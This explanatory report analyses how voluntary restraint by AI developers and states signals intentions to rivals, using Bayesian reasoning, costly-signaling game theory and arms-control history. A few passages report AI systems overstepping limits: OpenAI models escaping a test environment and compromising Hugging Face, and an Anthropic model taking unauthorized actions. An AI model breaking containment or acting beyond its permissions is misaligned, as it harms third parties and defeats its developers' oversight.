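# How One AI Actor's Voluntary Restraint Informs and Changes What Others Do

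## What voluntary restraint is and what others can read in it

An AI developer or a state practices voluntary restraint when it holds back from something it could do and would gain from, even though no law or agreement requires it to. A company may stop training a model, keep a finished one from the public, or promise to stop at some future point. Competitors, governments and investors then have to decide what the act means and whether to respond. Political scientists have studied a similar problem, in which one armed state tries to convince another that it means no harm. Economists have studied races in which each firm sets its speed partly in response to the others.

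Restraint is voluntary only if no law compelled it. If a law did, an observer would learn something about the law but very little about the actor. It also counts as restraint only if the actor gave up something it could have gained by going ahead. Outsiders can seldom check whether there was anything to gain, and much of the disagreement over particular cases is about that question.

### Three forms, and how much of each is visible

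A pause stops work that is under way or about to begin, usually the training of a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced one on August 18, 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. The pause was only partial, since smaller runs continued, as did the work on Astra, an upcoming model, that met new security rules. Outsiders could read the statement, but they could not see the computing clusters, OpenAI's earlier schedule, or the behavior of the unreleased models. Until a developer reports a pause, a rival may not know about it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's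 competitor Anthropic disclosed only around the start of September that it had halted some training for several weeks.

A withheld release is a finished model that its developer keeps from the public or gives only to chosen users. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding flaws in software, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a similar step in August. Outsiders can usually learn more from a withheld release than from a pause, because the chosen users can try the model and the developer may publish test results. They still do not know what it would cost to serve the model to everyone, or whether the developer has enough computing capacity to do so. The developer can also keep racing by using the model internally to build the next one, and outsiders cannot tell how much it is doing this.

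A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. Developers set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link each threshold to the safeguards it requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, requires stricter protections if, for example, a model could help someone make biological weapons. Anyone can read such a policy, but they can't tell from the text whether the developer will honor it, and the promise requires little of the developer until a model nears the threshold.

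When a model comes near a threshold, it may still be unclear whether it has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk in a February 2026 review of its own policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results too, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. A developer can also change the policy that sets the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that OpenAI said it was releasing Astra more slowly because it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, and that within two weeks it said it was rewriting that framework.

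### Five readings of the same act

A rival who hears of a pause might draw at least five conclusions, with different implications for what the rival should do. OpenAI's August pause provided some evidence for each.

A developer may hold back because its technology could be dangerous. OpenAI gave this reason, explaining that in July its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Astra might be even more capable. A rival with similar systems then has reason to inspect its own. That reason is stronger if the danger comes from methods all developers use than if it comes from one developer's unusual choices. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* took the view that Mythos's hacking skill came from shared methods, attributing it to general improvements rather than specialized training.

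Restraint may instead show that the actor is trustworthy. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's pause a positive sign. A rival that agrees has less to fear from letting OpenAI lead, and so less reason to race.

A developer that slows down may also be ahead, since one without powerful systems has little to pause. OpenAI mentioned "rapid progress in our internal research" in the statement that announced its slowdown, and someone who focuses on that phrase may want to speed up.

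The opposite inference, that the restrainer is behind or short of something it needs, gives a rival who accepts it an opportunity to press its advantage. Anthropic came close to publicly drawing this inference about OpenAI when it argued that its own guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In April, OpenAI had given grounds for the same inference about Anthropic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent some of its investors a note after the Mythos announcement. According to Quartz (2026), the note put OpenAI's 2025 computing capacity at 1.9 gigawatts against Anthropic's 1.4 and portrayed Anthropic as constrained by a lack of computing power. Gizmodo later judged that such limits probably mattered at least as much as safety in Anthropic's decision to restrict the model.

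Last, the restraint may be a commercial or political maneuver. Both companies expected to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for prudence is valuable to a company in that position. When OpenAI again announced a halt in September, experts interviewed for the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (BFM.ru) doubted that the company would give its competitors time and suspected a public-relations motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related suspicion about Anthropic, pointing out that its chief executive wanted a slower industry while the company was winning the race and preparing its own stock-market listing.

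Several of these can be true at once. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and also that more of its researchers would leave without a pause. Investors face the same ambiguity. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent in November after it delayed training its next model, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that unconfirmed rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend. Buyers may have been reassured by the delay or impressed by the rumored breakthrough.

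### How far one act should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem more exact. For a rival wondering whether a hazard is real, it runs:

$$\frac{P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{pause})}{P(\text{no hazard} \mid \text{pause})} = \frac{P(\text{hazard})}{P(\text{no hazard})} \times \frac{P(\text{pause} \mid \text{hazard})}{P(\text{pause} \mid \text{no hazard})}$$

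How much a pause should change a rival's belief that a hazard is real depends on how much more likely the developer would be to pause if it were real than if it were not. Suppose the rival starts with a 20 percent belief that the hazard is real, and thinks the developer would pause 60 percent of the time if it were and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such cases, the hazard is real in 20, and the developer pauses in 12 of those. There is no hazard in the other 80, and the developer pauses in 16 of those. The hazard is therefore real in 12 of the 28 cases with a pause, so a pause should raise the rival's belief from 20 to about 43 percent. If the rival thought the developer was equally likely to pause either way, its belief should stay at 20 percent.

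Other explanations weaken the evidence by changing that fraction. If the rival learns that the developer is short of computing capacity and would probably have delayed anyway, the chances of a pause might become 80 percent with a hazard and 70 percent without one. The same pause would then raise the rival's belief in a hazard only to about 22 percent. Explanations involving resources and maneuvers therefore matter even to someone who cares only about danger. The absence of a pause is also evidence. With the original figures, it should lower the belief to about 11 percent, provided that the rival would have heard of any pause.

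A rival also revises more than one belief at once. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a hazard and chooses whether to publish it while a competitor watches. The competitor learns that the hazard is real, which makes rushing riskier. But it also revises its estimate of how far the laboratory has got, which can make catching up more valuable, so it can accelerate even if it fully believes the warning.

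In game theory, an actor's type is the hidden trait that observers want to learn. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, the type is the laboratory's progress, but in other work it is more often the actor's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models games in which one state expects powerful AI to give it a decisive strategic advantage over another. The weaker state does not know whether the stronger one would use that advantage against its sovereignty, and might start a preventive conflict out of fear. The stronger state therefore wants to signal that it would hold back.

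If only a state that really would hold back sends the signal, the types separate, and the observer learns which one it faces. If a predatory state would send the same signal, the types pool, the last fraction in Bayes' rule equals one, and the observer should believe what it believed before. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026, which called for ways to slow AI development, looks like a case of pooling. Axios reported that all the frontier AI companies had signed it, so a signature could not help anyone tell a careful company from a careless one. Most real cases fall between pooling and full separation, with both types sometimes holding back but one doing so more often.

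### Changing what a rival gains by racing

A pause can change a rival's situation even if the rival infers nothing from it about the motives of the firm that paused. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate that neither firm controls. When the leader stops, the follower begins to catch up if it keeps moving, and the distance between the most advanced AI and the safety threshold begins to shrink.

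Two actors' decisions about restraint are strategic substitutes when one actor's restraint makes restraint less attractive to the other, for example because a leader's pause gives a follower a chance to take the lead. They are strategic complements when it makes restraint more attractive, for example because a follower loses less by slowing down if the leader has slowed too.

People seem capable of both responses. The participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) chose between Safe and Unsafe development in a simplified race. Their opponent's earlier behavior influenced their choices, and those who were behind leaned more toward Unsafe. This reciprocity is a complement. The effect of position is harder to classify, because a leader who pauses lets the follower catch up, which should make the follower less inclined to choose Unsafe, but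 a leader who pauses for long enough falls behind.

The distinction between beliefs and incentives matters most if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer slowing down together to racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied that description to the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition and acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing alone. In a strict, one-time prisoner's dilemma, trust would not change the outcome, because a developer convinced that its rival had stopped would still do better by racing.

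The real situation may be less rigid. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that could both pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A mutual pause can be stable under more conditions when the winner's advantage is smaller. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes pausing rational under more conditions. If that is right, a pause can backfire by persuading a rival that superintelligence can be built, which may remove the doubt that had kept the rival slow.

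### Why similar behavior does not prove influence

Two developers may pause within weeks of each other because they are responding to similar events, rather than because one is imitating the other. In August and September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause and Anthropic reported one about two weeks later. OpenAI's pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's followed two incidents it had reported in late July, in one of which a model took unauthorized actions. Every major laboratory reported cyber incidents around that time. Such a run of incidents is a common shock, an outside event that affects several actors at once, and it could have led both companies to stop even if neither had been watching the other. Anthropic's halt may well have begun before OpenAI announced its own, since it had lasted several weeks by the time Anthropic disclosed it.

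Shared outside pressure can have the same effect more slowly. Both companies were dealing with a voluntary federal review process, worried researchers and an approaching share sale. Or the second actor may be carrying out a plan it already had. OpenAI had been running a program of restricted access for cybersecurity users since February, so its expansion of the program shortly after the Mythos announcement may not have been a reply. Ding concludes that it is impossible to establish from public records whether the announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that its policy encouraged others, which cites the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within a few months. Influence would produce that timing, but so might a worry that all three companies shared.

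Better evidence could in principle come from comparing what the second actor did with its dated plans for computing and deployment from before the first actor held back. Ding recommends this comparison, which would show whether the second actor changed course, and warns against confusing a faster push for capabilities with wider access for defenders. To separate influence from a common shock, researchers could compare developers that experienced the same incidents but differed in whether they knew of the rival's pause. To test for outside pressure, they could look at developers that faced the same regulators and investors before anyone had held back. Copied details would also suggest influence, because two companies reacting to the same incident might both write safety policies but would be unlikely to arrive separately at the same unusual definitions.

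Occasionally an actor says what prompted its decision. OpenAI reported that it began working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough. That was a response to a rival's progress, and a company has little reason to invent it. Testimony about restraint deserves more suspicion, because a developer benefits from claiming that its caution was its own idea and that rivals forced it to hurry. A rival that appears to do nothing may also have responded, by dropping a plan to go faster and keeping to its old schedule, but only its internal records would show that.

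## When restraint is credible evidence of good intentions

Political scientists have studied the idea that an actor pauses because it means no harm longer than any other interpretation of a pause. They start from Robert Jervis's 1970 distinction between signals and indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that an actor can send signals "on the cheap," while indices are too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously is a signal in this sense. How it divides its computing power between safety research and training is closer to an index. Scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals instead.

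Observers learn from a costly signal only if an actor of a different type would not have found it worth sending, so the size of the sacrifice alone proves nothing. If every type would send the signal, or none would, observers learn nothing about which type they are dealing with.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by bearing them up front, as a state does when it mobilizes troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, typically the anger of a public that heard the promise. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differ in when the cost arises and whether it depends on following through, and added the two remaining combinations. Installment costs arise in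 the future whatever the actor does. Reducible costs arise up front, but the actor can recover them by following through.

Fearon and Quek were mainly interested in threats, where following through means fighting. For restraint it means continuing to hold back.

| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | What holding back does to the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | Nothing | Revenue a developer loses by delaying a product |
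| Installment | Later | Nothing | A binding contract to fund embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) for five years |
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking the promise | Avoids it | Reputation a developer would lose by ignoring its own capability threshold |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers some or all of it | Money that a trustee returns if the developer keeps its promise |

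Real gestures usually combine these kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an installment cost. A developer that announces a six-month pause gives up revenue it can't recover and also ties its hands, since everyone will notice if it resumes after two months. An actor may stop paying installment costs, so, as Quek points out, a promise of future payments may need a tied-hands penalty behind it.

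A cost is also credible evidence only if the actor would not have incurred it anyway. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that applied the four mechanisms to AI in 2023, listed large investments in testing facilities among the sunk costs, but a developer wants good tests for its own reasons. *Demonstrating Restraint* similarly argues that spending on research into getting models to follow their written specifications may be a weak signal unless a public promise of restraint comes with it, because developers and governments benefit from the research regardless.

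Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tied hands and installment costs showed the same pattern. A small cost did not raise credibility, and even a large installment cost had no statistically clear advantage over no cost. Only reducible costs raised credibility at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

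The wording of the four descriptions probably affected the scores a good deal, so we can't safely conclude that reducible costs work best. A threat with no cost is the same threat under all four descriptions, yet its scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That spread is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Reducible costs had the lowest score when the threat had no cost, and with a high cost they scored about the same as tied hands (4.95 against 4.91).

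Small costs worked poorly, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of commitment, because a committed actor would have sent a bigger one. Quek did not test whether the same holds for reassurance, but if it does, a short or partial pause may persuade a rival no better than a press release would.

### Why the exploiter must find the gesture too expensive

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how two states that both want to cooperate can learn this about each other. Each player in his model is either trustworthy or an exploiter, and knows its own type but can only assign a probability to the other's. A trustworthy player would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than take advantage of it, while an exploiter would rather take advantage. Both types suffer equally if they cooperate and the other side does not. Kydd found that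 reassurance is possible if trustworthy players are more willing than exploiters to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In a simplified, one-sided example, a developer is considering a pause, and its rival thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the developer is trustworthy. The rival will slow down in return if that probability reaches 0.6. Such a slowdown is worth 10 to a trustworthy developer, which wants time for safety work, and 4 to an exploiter, which would use it to gain a little ground. If the direct loss from pausing is 6, a trustworthy developer comes out 4 ahead, but an exploiter would end up 2 behind and so doesn't pause. A rival that sees a pause can therefore be sure the developer is trustworthy. The same is true of any direct loss between 4 and 10. Above 10, neither type would pause, and below 4, an exploiter would pause too if it expected the rival to respond.

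The rival can put up with some imitation. If exploiters copy the pause with probability $m$, its belief on seeing one becomes

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6m}$$

which stays at or above 0.6 as long as $m$ is no more than 4/9. Out of 100 such developers, all 40 trustworthy ones pause, and the rival will still reciprocate if up to about 26 of the 60 exploiters do the same. If 30 of them do, its belief falls to 0.57 and it keeps racing.

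This means that a trustworthy developer can gain less from a pause that sacrifices little than from one that sacrifices more. Suppose a developer gives up only 2 by pausing. If every exploiter copied the pause, the rival would stop responding, and exploiters would lose by copying. In equilibrium, exploiters copy it four times in nine, which puts the rival's trust exactly at its threshold of 0.6, and the rival slows down half the time. An exploiter's expected gain from copying (half of 4) then equals the 2 it gives up. A trustworthy developer nets 3, which is half of 10 minus the 2 it gives up. Had it chosen a pause that sacrificed slightly more than 4, exploiters would not have copied it, and it would have netted nearly 6. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) finds a similar balance in a model where successive generations of players inherit a conflict. When the sacrifice is in an intermediate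 range, bad types imitate good ones just often enough that the other side is barely willing to believe them.

All of this depends on the trustworthy developer gaining more from the rival's slowdown than an exploiter would. If the numbers were swapped, the slowdown would be worth 10 to an exploiter, who plans to turn the lead into dominance, and 4 to a trustworthy developer. A pause that meant the same loss for both could then no longer show that a developer was trustworthy. If the loss were below 4, both types would want to pause. Between 4 and 10, only an exploiter could find pausing worthwhile, so a pause would be evidence of bad intentions. The trustworthy developer would need a gesture that hurts an exploiter more, such as giving an outside body a veto over any use of its models in cyberattacks. A company with no plans for such attacks might lose 3 by doing this, while one that was counting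 on them might lose 12.

In Kydd's own model, restraint works this way without any special design, because an exploiter that cooperates passes up a chance to exploit. The model has two rounds, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives it simple payoffs. In the second round, a trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other, 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. An exploiter gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other, and its other payoffs are the same. First-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by $\alpha$, the relative importance of the first round, and $t$ is each player's initial belief that the other is trustworthy.

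An exploiter that cooperates in the first round gives up $\alpha$ whichever type it meets, in exchange for a chance $t$ of taking 2 from a deceived partner in the second. It will not bother if $\alpha$ is at least $2t$. A trustworthy player that cooperates gains $\alpha + 2$ if the other is trustworthy and loses $\alpha$ if it is not, so it will take the risk if $t(\alpha + 2)$ is at least $(1-t)\alpha$. When $t$ is below one half, the types therefore separate if

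$$2t \le \alpha \le \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

Kydd concludes, optimistically, that some suitable opening move exists however little the players trust each other. But the range of suitable moves shrinks quickly as trust falls. When trust is one third, $\alpha$ can be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. When trust is 0.1, it must be between 0.2 and 0.25, so two wary rivals would need to judge the stakes almost perfectly.

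Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play this game for money. The effects were in the predicted direction. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative opening moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, and the other players' beliefs changed accordingly. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate stakes. But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. With initial trust at one third, trustworthy pairs ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes, where the model predicts success for at least some values. People who began suspicious tended to stay that way, which is discouraging for rival AI companies and even more so for rival governments.

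### A state that expects a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers the hard case, in which the exploiter has the most to gain. In the paper, the stronger state is the United States, which could get its way against any rival indefinitely if it had a decisive strategic advantage.

The paper's games run in three steps. The stronger state learns whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses a signal of size $m$. The weaker state sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does not, the stronger state gains its advantage and either exploits it or holds back. In all four games the weaker state loses $c$ in a war, a larger amount $V_B$ if the stronger state exploits it, and nothing if the stronger state holds back. The games differ only in how much the signal reduces the stronger state's payoff and when. These are the payoffs of an aggressive state,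 which gains $V_D$ from exploitation. A restrained state has the same payoffs with $V_D$ set to zero.

| Signal | The weaker state attacks | No attack, and the stronger state exploits | No attack, and the stronger state holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | $-c$ | $V_D - m$ | $0$ |
| Sunk costs | $-c - m$ | $V_D - m$ | $-m$ |
| Installment costs | $-c$ | $V_D - m$ | $-m$ |
| Reducible costs | $-c - m$ | $V_D - m$ | $0$ |

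In the basic version, none of the four signals separates the types. If a signal prevents an attack, an aggressive state also wants to send it, because it needs peace until its advantage arrives. With sunk or installment costs, the signal would have to cost more than $V_D + c$ to deter an aggressive state from sending it. But a restrained state gains only $c$ from avoiding the war, so it would stop sending the signal once the cost exceeded $c$, as in the swapped example. These costs also don't change what happens afterwards. The aggressive state has incurred $m$ whether or not it exploits its advantage, so it exploits it.

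Tied hands and reducible costs work differently, because the stronger state bears the penalty $m$ only if it exploits its advantage. If $m$ is at least as large as $V_D$, even an aggressive state prefers to hold back. Both types then send the signal, so the weaker state doesn't learn which type it faces, but it has no reason to attack. A large enough penalty can therefore reassure a rival without providing evidence of good intentions.

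The paper also considers an aggressive state that fears leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might catch up. If this fear is at least as great as the cost of war, a tied-hands signal can separate the types, provided $m$ is at least $V_D + c$. Reducible costs can separate them too, but sunk and installment costs still cannot. However, separation is a poor goal here, because an aggressive state declines to send the signal and the weaker state attacks it. When both types accept a large enough penalty, there is no war.

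It is hard to find a penalty that large. *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that reputation would be enough. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country profits, and a state with a decisive advantage may no longer care what other governments think. The paper considers reducible costs more promising because they involve actual assets. For example, the United States could house a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a deposit that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer, and an aggressive state might take the chips back by force.

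What the paper calls foreclosure guarantees are even more ambitious. They would make exploitation impossible or nearly so. One example is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attack. To believe a guarantee about AI systems, an adversary would have to confirm that the systems it knows about cannot or will not help to threaten it, and that there are no secret ones. The technology for checking this is immature.

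For the near term, the authors favor a package of weaker measures, including sustained diplomacy, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the written specifications of American models, officials with a record of restraint, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force. They expect no single measure to suffice but think several together might. Some could backfire. For example, new oversight rules for secret weapons programs that use AI might reassure an adversary about American intentions but also alert it that such weapons were coming.

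Modest measures can be enough to reassure an adversary that is unsure the United States will ever gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the adversary would lose 15 in a preventive war and 100 if it were exploited. It will attack only if it puts the chance of exploitation above 15 percent. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the signals must convince it that the United States is at most 15 percent likely to be aggressive. If it thinks the advantage is only 40 percent likely, that figure can be as high as 37.5 percent. This is why the paper considers restraint much more feasible under realistic uncertainty than in its hardest case. For the same reason, the same promises will become less reassuring as the advantage comes to look more certain.

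The problem is milder for AI companies. A company that wins the race still answers to courts, customers and a government, so it would gain less from exploiting its lead and would be more likely to face effective penalties. How much milder the problem is depends on how far one expects powerful AI to loosen those constraints.

### How well the assumptions hold

In the models, the rival knows what a gesture costs. Quek told his participants the cost, but a company watching another's pause has to guess. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the pause might have cost 6, or only 2 because the developer was short of computing capacity anyway, and the rival considers these equally likely. If exploiters pause whenever the cost is 2, they pause half the time. The rival's belief then reaches only 0.57, so even a pause that did cost 6 fails to reassure it.

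The problem is similar for states judging each other's weapons moratoria, and intelligence gathering only partly solves it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that the United States has followed China's AI progress closely for years and assumes that China does likewise. But knowing how far a rival has advanced does not show what it gives up by delaying. The developer could open its schedules and computing records to inspection, but CSET's *Decoding Intentions* warns that costly signals involve tensions between transparency, privacy and security.

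The cost of a signal may also change once people expect it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) asks how easily a company could signal good intentions without taking the action behind the signal, and how perverse incentives change the signal's meaning over time. If investors came to reward pauses reliably, for example, a pause would pay for itself. Exploiters would then want to pause whatever their rivals did, and rivals would have no reason to take a pause as a sign of good faith.

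Real actors also fall into more than two types. In the two-type example, a developer that keeps going when a pause costs 6 must be an exploiter. But if half of the trustworthy developers can't afford a pause because they have debts or impatient investors, then out of 100 developers, 60 exploiters and 20 trustworthy developers keep going. A rival should therefore assume a 25 percent chance, not zero, that a developer that keeps going is trustworthy.

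A developer can also be trustworthy about one thing and ruthless about another. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this ambiguity makes it harder for a state to reassure others than to convince an opponent that it is willing to fight. States in a dispute have reason to reveal what they care about most, because they want concessions on it. A state trying to appear harmless wants others to think that its cooperative acts concern the issues that matter most to them. A developer might stop training because it sincerely fears cyberattacks and still intend to crush its competitors, who would be wrong to read its caution as goodwill.

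An actor's intentions may change, and even if they don't, its circumstances may. Yoder uses China in the early 2000s as an example. China cooperated with American-led institutions, as a friendly power would, but a hostile power would have done the same to avoid containment while it grew. American observers could not tell whether China was friendly or hostile. The same reasoning suggests that restraint by an AI developer that is behind and depends on regulators' goodwill is weaker evidence of good intentions than restraint by a leader with few constraints.

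*Demonstrating Restraint* calculates that if a restrained state has a probability $p$ of turning aggressive before its advantage arrives, the weaker state refrains from attacking only if $p$ is no more than $c/V_B$, or 15 percent with the figures above. The calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. This makes sense if the signal worked by revealing the state's intentions, because that evidence is worthless once the intentions change. But the paper applies the assumption to tied hands, where it is too pessimistic. A penalty larger than $V_D$ would also hold back a newly aggressive state, unless the state had come to value exploiting its advantage more than avoiding the penalty. A developer whose board or owners may change therefore has a reason to prefer binding penalties to signals that only reveal its current intentions.

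Finally, the basic models have a single observer, but an act of restraint usually has many. A pause meant to reassure one rival also lets all the others gain on the developer. Suppose a trustworthy developer would lose 6 by pausing and gain 10 if the rival reciprocated. If the other rivals take business worth another 5 during the pause, the total loss of 11 exceeds the gain, and the developer will not pause. Yoder sees this as a general handicap of reassurance. A state that stakes its reputation on a threat loses nothing if it really means to fight, whereas a state that disarms to reassure one neighbor becomes more vulnerable to the others even if it is entirely sincere.

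Observers may also disagree about the same signal. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran an experiment with members of Israel's parliament. They found that sunk costs and tied hands both influenced how leaders and the public judged resolve, but they challenge the usual assumption that all audiences are alike.

Tying one's hands makes a promise credible only if an audience will punish the actor for breaking it, and the evidence on this is mixed. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all, while *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a survey experiment in which the prospect of punishment did make assurances credible. A developer's employees and investors are best placed to punish a broken promise. Employees can leave, but investors may be the ones urging the developer to break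 it.

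## What rivals did when states held back weapons unilaterally

The signaling models describe what a rival should conclude from restraint. Arms control history offers some evidence of what rivals do conclude, because states have several times given up a weapon, or stopped testing one, before any rival agreed to do the same. Four such cases between 1969 and 2022 had very different outcomes. One rival matched the restraint within eight days, and another refused to. A third signed a treaty and secretly built more of the weapon. In the most recent case, dozens of states followed, but none of the other states that had tested the weapon did.

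### Osgood's recipe and its laboratory tests

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a state to use unilateral restraint deliberately, called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. He thought that mutual fear drove the arms race, and that one side could reverse it with a series of small conciliatory steps, without waiting for an agreement.

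A state that follows the recipe begins by announcing that it wants to reduce tension. It announces each step in advance, describes it as part of a series, and carries it out on schedule whatever the rival has promised. It invites a response but leaves the form open, since demanding a particular concession would turn the step into an ordinary bargaining offer. The steps should be easy to check, and none should damage the state's ability to retaliate. They start small and grow only as the rival responds. If the rival takes advantage, the state retaliates in proportion and then resumes the series. Osgood also wanted the state to continue for a while without any response, because a suspicious rival will probably dismiss the first step as a trick.

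In Kydd's model, one gesture of the right size can reveal an actor's type. Osgood relied instead on a long series of small concessions, on the theory that a deceiver could easily make one but would find it hard to keep making them.

Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence in *Trust Development, the GRIT Proposal, and the Effects of Conciliatory Acts on Conflict and Cooperation* (1978). Most of the experiments were repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a student played against an opponent whose moves the experimenters had programmed. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick's 1968 experiment looked more like an arms race. Students held missiles that they could convert into factories. Both players did well if both converted, but a player who kept more missiles gained at the other's expense. The programmed opponent matched some students' last level of armament and went slightly lower with others,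 and in some games it truthfully announced its next move. Students cooperated more with either program than with each other, and the program that went slightly lower did best when it announced its moves.

Other experiments tested promises. The program sent messages saying it would cooperate, and the experimenters varied how often it then did so. Students relied more on the messages when earlier ones had proved true. Lindskold concluded that the evidence supported most of Osgood's rules, including announcing steps and then carrying them out. In the same year, he and Michael Collins found that GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), and that it worked on groups as well as individuals.

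The rule about keeping the ability to retaliate also matters. In 1965, Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford ran a bargaining game in which students faced an opponent programmed to explain its pacifist principles and refuse to hurt them, even when they exploited it. Most of the students who had set out to dominate it kept doing so.

In all these games, the players knew the payoffs and saw each move as soon as the other side had made it. They also played for small stakes and had no generals or voters to persuade. The experiments therefore show that announced, repeated concessions can win over a person who can see them, but a rival government often can't see the concessions made to it.

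GRIT's supporters have usually cited President John F. Kennedy's speech of June 10, 1963, which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni analyzed in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). Kennedy said that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did too, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. But on the day of the speech the three governments also announced high-level talks in Moscow for July, so the speech probably improved the mood for a negotiation they had already decided to try.

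### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons program. Over the next three years the country destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and began converting its laboratories to other uses.

The United States lost little by renouncing germ weapons. American officials had concluded that the weapons were of little military use, and they still had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Because any state, whatever its intentions, could have made the same gesture with little sacrifice, Soviet leaders could not learn much from it about American intentions in general. They could learn that a country with long experience of germ weapons did not think them worth keeping.

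The Soviet Union seemed to reciprocate in public while it expanded its own biological weapons program. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that it first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, reversed its position in 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty did not provide for on-site inspection. At the end of 1971, the Central Committee of the Communist Party had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program. The program eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, and some of its factories could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of receiving an order. Anyone judging by visible behavior in 1972 would have counted Nixon's unilateral decision as a success.

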